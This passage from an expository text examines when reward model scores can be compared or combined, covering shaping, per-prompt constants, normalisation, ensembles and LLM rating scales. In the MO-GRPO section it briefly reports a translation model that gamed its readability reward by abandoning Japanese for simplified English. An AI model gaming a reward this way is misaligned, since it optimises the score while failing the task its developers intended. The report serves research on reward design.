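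Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to choose the environments. Their algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment. Once it has a reliable estimate of the reward, it collects more wherever they would add the most information. They prove that after n rounds, the largest loss in any available environment is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that we know how noisy the expert's choices are.

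### Making a reward easier to inspect

If many rewards lead to the same behaviour, we can choose the one that is easiest for a person to check. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, do this by searching for the simplest reward that differs from the learned one only by shaping. They leave out successor redistribution because it might change the best policy in a new environment.

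Jenner and Gleave measure simplicity in two ways. A sparse reward is close to 0 at most steps, so they minimise the average of |R| or of log(1 + |R|). A smooth reward changes little from one step to the next, so they minimise the average change. A neural network represents the potential, and training adjusts it to make the reward as simple as possible. The method needs only the learned reward's outputs, so it works for any kind of reward model. They suggest showing a person the results of several such measures.

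The absolute values of the shaped two-route rewards, 3, 13 and −10, add up to 26. The smallest total shaping can reach is 1, for example with rewards of −1, 0 and 0, which make it obvious that the short route is worse by 1. Rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same total, but the logarithmic measure gives a better score to the version with only one nonzero reward.

Jenner and Gleave took a reward for reaching one corner of a 10 × 10 grid and disguised it with several kinds of shaping, including random potentials. Their method recovered something close to the original each time. It worked less well on rewards learned from simulated comparisons or demonstrations in the grid, which remained hard to read. Jenner and Gleave suggest that these rewards contained real errors, since shaping couldn't remove the noise.

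Jenner and Gleave also tested the method on mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill. The method made learned rewards noticeably simpler but left some noise, which they again interpret as errors in the rewards. This interpretation is plausible because the method recovered the true reward exactly, up to a constant, from two of three shaped versions. But it only simplified the third and most complex version, so some of the remaining complexity in a learned reward could come from an imperfect search. They judged the results by looking at plots and didn't test whether the plots helped other people find more mistakes.

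They warn that an agent trained on the original reward may not behave as the simplified one suggests, because shaping can make learning easier or harder. For example, the simple learner described earlier settles on the short route three times in four when trained on rewards of 8, 0 and 10, although someone who saw the equivalent simplified rewards of −1, 0 and 0 would expect it to take the long route.

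## Comparing and combining separately trained reward models

People often compare reward scores between models, between prompts, or before and after training, and they also add scores from different models. Whether these comparisons and sums mean anything depends on which transformations of the scores are consistent with the evidence.

### Verdicts on common claims

When two reward models, A and B, are each trained on pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, each model's scores include their own arbitrary constant for every prompt. The unit of each model's scores is also arbitrary if we don't know how noisy the choices were or if someone has rescaled the scores since training. The table applies the test of meaningfulness to some common claims.

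| Claim | Meaningful if only the constants are arbitrary? | Meaningful if the units are too? | What would rescue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores this answer higher than B does | no | no | a reference answer scored by both models, and a shared unit |
| Answers to this prompt score lower than answers to that one | no | no | ratings on one scale, or comparisons between prompts |
| Training raised mean reward by 2 (same prompts) | yes | only "raised" | a known unit |
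| A is more accurate than B | yes | yes | |
| A has twice the variance of B (within a prompt) | yes | no | a shared unit |
| This gap is twice that gap (both from A) | yes | yes | |
| Answers above zero are acceptable | no | no | for each prompt, an answer that people find barely acceptable |

Suppose reward model A scores an answer 3.2 and reward model B scores it 1.5. Adding 2 to all of B's scores for that prompt would make B's score higher than A's without changing the differences between B's scores. To compare the models fairly, we can score a reference answer with both. If A gives the reference 3.0 and B gives it 0.5, the answer leads by 0.2 under A and by 1.0 under B. A therefore predicts that people will choose the answer over the reference 55% of the time, and B predicts 73%. If we don't know the units of the scores, we can collect new human comparisons as a calibration set and find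 the multiplier for each model that best fits its predictions to people's choices.

When we measure the effect of training on mean reward, the constants cancel only if the prompts stay the same. *Poolwise* ranked five language models by mean score when they answered different mixes of prompts. This ranking differed from the ranking on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of 20 trials, depending on the reward model. Even with fixed prompts, "training tripled the mean reward" isn't meaningful, because adding 10 to every score turns a rise from 1 to 3 into a rise from 11 to 13.

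As we saw, increasing transformations don't affect accuracy, so we can compare the accuracy of two models as long as we test them on the same pairs. Variance does depend on the unit of reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². For answers to a single prompt, we can therefore compare two models' variances only if their rewards share a unit. If we calculate the variance over answers to many prompts, a shared unit isn't enough, because the variance also depends on the arbitrary constant added to the rewards for each prompt.

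If all prompts share one unit, the unit cancels in a ratio of two reward gaps from the same model, even when the gaps come from different prompts.

The InstructGPT team set the average score of human demonstrations to 0. This adds the same constant to the scores for every prompt, but making zero a threshold of acceptability would require a separate constant for each prompt.

### Finding a common zero for different prompts

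Training comparisons don't determine the constant for each prompt, but the constants a trained network ends up with can still be informative. *Poolwise* tested six public reward models on 378 prompts, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one.

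The researchers then removed the constants by subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models. The drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three models trained on pairwise choices and 0.07 to 0.15 for the three trained on ratings. The constants are probably informative because a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If completeness helps an answer win against others to the same prompt, complete answers to other prompts will probably score well too.

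Thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the data kept 26–35% in the other half. On a related dataset, they kept 46–60% for five of the six models, so we can't rely on them without checking them against other evidence.

Ratings can supply the missing information during training. *Poolwise* trained small reward models on groups of four rated answers. One version had to match the average rating for each prompt, and another had to match only the differences within a prompt. For the larger of two model sizes, the version that learned the averages selected answers rated 0.12 points higher, although its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Shuffling the averages between prompts removed the benefit. The practical value of better selection is unclear, because a preliminary test found no difference between language models trained on answers selected with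 and without the constants.

### Adding different rewards

Suppose we add the scores from a helpfulness reward model and a safety reward model. A detailed answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a cautious answer scores 1 for each, so the detailed answer wins by 3 to 2. If we triple the safety scores, it loses by 3 to 4. Each model still ranks the two answers in the same order, but the ranking by total score has reversed because the total depends on how many points of helpfulness a point of safety is worth.

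A sum doesn't need a shared zero, since adding a constant to both safety scores raises both totals equally. It does depend on the units, so we can be sure that one answer has the higher total in any units only if it scores higher on both rewards. Multiplying the scores instead requires a shared zero but not shared units. The products are 3 × 0 = 0 for the detailed answer and 1 × 1 = 1 for the cautious one, and tripling the safety scores leaves the cautious answer ahead. But if we add 1 to both safety scores, the products become 3 and 2, and the detailed answer wins.

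If both models use the Bradley–Terry formula, their scores share a unit in one sense, because a lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. This doesn't show that a point of safety matters as much as a point of helpfulness, since the more obvious difference may be the less important one. A spelling error, for example, may be easier to notice than a dangerous dose. To compare the two scales, we could ask people to judge answers overall. If they found an answer that led by one point on safety as good as one that led by two points on helpfulness, one point of safety would be worth two points of helpfulness.

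Scores often have very different ranges. *SCORE* (2025), a paper on generating audio, combines a 0-to-1 score for how well a sound matches its description with a 0-to-10 score for sound quality. If the two were simply added, a difference of one tenth of the range would change the total by 1 for quality but only 0.1 for the match.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows how differences in reward variance affect training with GRPO, which adds the rewards and then standardises the total within each group of answers. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the final advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the more variable reward. MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations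 0.71. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant then has no effect.

They trained several language models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more. The table shows the results for a small Llama model. Another language model judged the overall quality of its translations against those of the untrained model.

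| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Add, then standardise | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Standardise, then add | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With the usual method, the model eventually stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the English in simpler English, which scored 0.99 out of 1 on the readability measure.

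Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also standardise the rewards separately before adding them, and report better results in tool use, mathematics and coding. They object that the usual method gives two answers the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Their method favours the better answer more strongly when it wins on two rewards instead of one.

Standardising first also discards the size of the differences between scores. For a group containing only the detailed and cautious answers, the helpfulness scores of 3 and 1 become 1 and −1, and the safety scores of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1. Both totals are 0, so the answers tie. They would still tie if the safety scores were 0 and 0.001, or 0 and 1,000. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that in larger groups, answers with equal weighted sums can receive different advantages. It presents this as a benefit because it preserves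 more detail about each reward. But if someone chose the weights to express how much each reward matters, training no longer follows that choice.

Two papers on image generation differ in whether they standardise rewards per prompt or across a batch of prompts. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) standardises a preference score and a checklist score separately for each prompt. It reports that training on either score alone lowered the other, while training on both raised both. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) standardises each reward over the whole batch, which preserves differences in importance between prompts.

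Even after standardisation, weights may not have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that training often improves an easy objective and neglects a harder one, even when the harder one has a larger weight. They recommend setting the easier reward to 0 unless the harder one reaches a threshold. The result then depends less on the exchange rate between the rewards, but it also depends on where their zero points are. Suppose a safe answer scores 1 for safety and −2 for helpfulness, for a total of −1. An unsafe answer scores 0 for safety, which is below the threshold, so its helpfulness also counts as 0. Its total of 0 is higher than the safe answer's.

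### Range and variance normalisation

When we don't know how much a unit of one reward is worth in units of another, we can estimate a conversion from the scores. Range normalisation rescales each reward's scores over a set of answers so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Variance normalisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Both remove each reward's arbitrary unit and additive constant, but once the rewards are combined, the two methods can rank the answers differently.

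Suppose we have ten answers to a prompt, including the detailed one and the cautious one. Of the other eight, four score 0 for helpfulness and four score 6. One of the answers that scores 6 for helpfulness is dangerous and scores −3 for safety. Of the remaining seven, three score 0 for safety and four score 1. Without normalisation, the detailed answer scores 2 points higher than the cautious one for helpfulness and 1 point lower for safety.

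| Method | Divide helpfulness by | Divide safety by | Detailed answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Range | 6 | 4 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 2.75 | 1.17 | −0.13 |
| Range, without the dangerous answer | 6 | 1 | −0.67 |

Range normalisation is easy to explain, and it gives each reward the same total stake, because moving from the worst answer to the best is worth exactly 1. But the unit depends only on those two extreme answers. In the last row, removing an answer nobody was considering reverses the choice between the other two.

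Variance normalisation uses every score, so a single outlier usually matters less. Ichihara and colleagues show that it also gives uncorrelated rewards equal correlations with the total. But it still depends on which answers we include. If nearly all of them are equally safe, trivial differences in safety can outweigh substantial differences in helpfulness.

Choosing a normalisation method is a value judgment about which differences in reward should count equally. Range normalisation gives the difference between the worst and best answers equal weight in both rewards, and variance normalisation does the same for a typical difference between answers. Someone who cares more about avoiding dangerous answers than about making good answers more helpful has no reason to accept either weighting.

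The resulting claims can be meaningful. For example, "The cautious answer has the higher total after variance normalisation over these ten answers" remains true if we change the units or zeros of the original scores. But we still need a reason to use that total. Roberts and colleagues similarly argue that information for a decision must be useful and legitimate as well as meaningful. They call information legitimate if the way people collect and use it respects the relevant legal, cultural and organisational constraints.

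Some comparisons don't need normalisation. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies range normalisation to each reward model's scores to allow a fair comparison, then records which of two answers each model scores higher. The normalisation can't change this record, because it preserves the order of each model's scores.

### Ensembles

The reward models in an ensemble estimate the same thing, so how to convert between their scales is partly an empirical question. We can score the same answers with two models and estimate how many points on one scale correspond to one point on the other. But when one model estimates safety and the other helpfulness, no such measurement can determine how much helpfulness a given gain in safety is worth.

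Constant differences between reward models can still cause problems, but adding the same constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change which answer has the higher average. Suppose model A scores a detailed answer 3 and a cautious answer 1, while model B scores them 0 and 1. The detailed answer averages 1.5 and the cautious answer averages 1. Adding a constant to both of B's scores changes both averages by the same amount, so the detailed answer stays ahead.

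A more conservative method ranks each answer by its lowest score, in case one of the models has overrated it. Model A gives the detailed answer 3 and the cautious answer 1, while model B gives them 0 and 1. The cautious answer wins, because its lowest score is 1 and the detailed answer's is 0. If we add 3 to both of B's scores, the detailed answer's lowest score rises to 3 while the cautious answer's stays at 1, so the detailed answer wins. The models also now appear to agree about the detailed answer instead of the cautious one. Disagreement between models is therefore a meaningful measure of uncertainty only if the models share a zero for each prompt.

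We can give the models a common zero point by subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer from all its scores. Every model then scores the reference at zero, whether or not its original score was accurate, so their agreement on that answer is not evidence of certainty. Subtracting each model's average score over several answers is less sensitive to an error on any one answer.

*DARC* (2026) combines several reward models to choose among answers. For each prompt, it subtracts each model's average score and divides by that model's standard deviation "to make aggregation meaningful". The subtraction is needed for the reasons above. Dividing separately for each prompt is more questionable because, as with GRPO, it can make one model's tiny differences count as much as another's large ones. Using a single divisor for each model, estimated from many prompts, would avoid this.

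### Pooling rewards across people

Suppose the scores of 3 and 1 are Ana's utilities for the detailed and cautious answers, and the scores of 0 and 1 are Ben's. The sum favours the detailed answer by 3 to 2. But by the lottery theorem, we can triple Ben's utilities without changing any of his preferences, and the sum then favours the cautious answer by 4 to 3. We therefore can't determine from Ben's choices, even between lotteries, which set of his utilities to add to Ana's.

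Economists have long debated this problem. In 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that there is no scientific way to test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so such claims rest on value judgments. John Harsanyi replied in the 1950s that we make these comparisons all the time, by imagining ourselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He thought this could be reasonable because people are psychologically similar in many ways.

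Harsanyi also proved a theorem that supports adding utilities. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the conditions of the lottery theorem, and so do a developer's preferences about what is best for everyone. If the developer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is, the developer's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, because tripling Ben's utilities and dividing his weight by three would give the same total. We need some other reason to choose them.

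Range normalisation would give Ana and Ben each a utility of 1 for their preferred answer and 0 for the other, which produces a tie. One could defend this as a rule of fairness, like giving everyone one vote. It is much less plausible as a measure of satisfaction, because it gives the same weight to someone who barely cares about the answers as to someone whose health depends on them.

Training one Bradley–Terry model on many people's choices also weights their preferences, but implicitly. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer the detailed answer, 40% strongly prefer the cautious one, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. The model then learns a reward for the detailed answer that is log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. The difference would be the same if the minority's preference were a hundred times stronger. The method avoids comparing the strength of different people's preferences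 only by ignoring strength.

### Rating scales for language models

Developers often ask a language model to rate text directly, for example from 1 to 5. Different models' ratings on the same scale seem to share a zero and a unit. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested how much such ratings depend on the design of the scale. They had five language models rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments.

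Each model rated texts on 16 scales, which differed in whether they allowed fractions, whether they included negative numbers, and how many points they had (3, 5, 11 or 21). Jo and colleagues converted all the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these features. On average, changing one feature moved a text's score by about 0.10 and moved about 20% of texts to a different third of the range.

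Rounding explains only part of this. Rounding evenly spread scores to a three-point scale moves them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues found when they stopped allowing fractions on the shortest scales. On 21-point scales, rounding would move scores by only about 0.013, but the actual change was 0.078.

The effect depended strongly on the subject. Changing one feature moved 8–10% of reviews to a different category for sentiment, 13–15% of news sentences for political leaning and 29–40% of comments for toxicity. On scales with negative numbers, the models seemed to use 0 to mean "not toxic". Converting a scale from −2 to 2 into one from 0 to 1 turns that 0 into 0.5, which counts as moderately toxic. The endpoints then match, but the models weren't using them in the same way on the two scales.

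Giving the models detailed rubrics made almost no difference. Jo and colleagues recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities such as toxicity, which can be absent but have no opposite. They also recommend checking important findings on a second scale. They studied ratings of human-written text, so the effect may be larger or smaller when models judge each other's answers.

Even on a single scale, equal steps may not represent equal differences. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. One Llama model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, and the spread of ratings over the same texts varied between models. Asking the models to compare pairs of texts gave better measurements than using their ratings directly. Averaging the possible ratings,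 weighted by the probability the model gave each one, worked better still.

### Linking human and model scales with an anchor

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) show in *Rating the Raters* how to compare ratings from people and language models without assuming that they use a scale in the same way. They used a survey with ten questions about hate speech, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Their method, which comes from Rasch measurement theory, models the choice between adjacent responses as

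log(odds of the more hateful response) = θ − δ − α − τ.

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's threshold for calling something hateful, and τ depends on the pair of responses. Adding 1 to every θ and every δ changes no predicted rating, so a scale fitted to human ratings and one fitted to model ratings each have an arbitrary zero.

Sachdeva and Boudol linked the two scales by shifting all the human difficulties by the same amount, so that the question about sentiment had the same difficulty on both. Comments ranked similarly on both scales (rank correlation 0.916), and the milder questions had similar spacing. But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further from the others on the models' scale than on the human scale, so a comment had to be more extreme before the models agreed with them.

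Anchoring both scales at the sentiment question assumes that people and models treat it alike. If we anchored them at the genocide question instead, the scales would match there and differ on the milder questions. The gaps between questions don't depend on the anchor, but they do depend on the unit, which reflects how consistently raters answer. More consistent raters would stretch the whole scale. Since the milder questions had similar spacing on both scales, a uniform stretch can't explain the difference at the severe end.

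In a second analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values fitted to human ratings. They estimated only the models' thresholds and the parameters for the response options. All nine models had lower overall thresholds than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily.

Shifting each model's ratings by a single constant wouldn't make them match human ratings. Compared with their overall thresholds, the models had lower thresholds for the general label of hate speech and generally higher ones for rating a comment as dehumanising, violent or genocidal. Their thresholds also depended on the target of the comment. All nine models had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims, and most had higher ones for comments about gay people.

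Reversing the order of the questions significantly raised the thresholds of four models, cutting their odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent responses by 24% to 46%. An anchor measured with the questions in one order may therefore give the wrong correction for ratings collected in another order.
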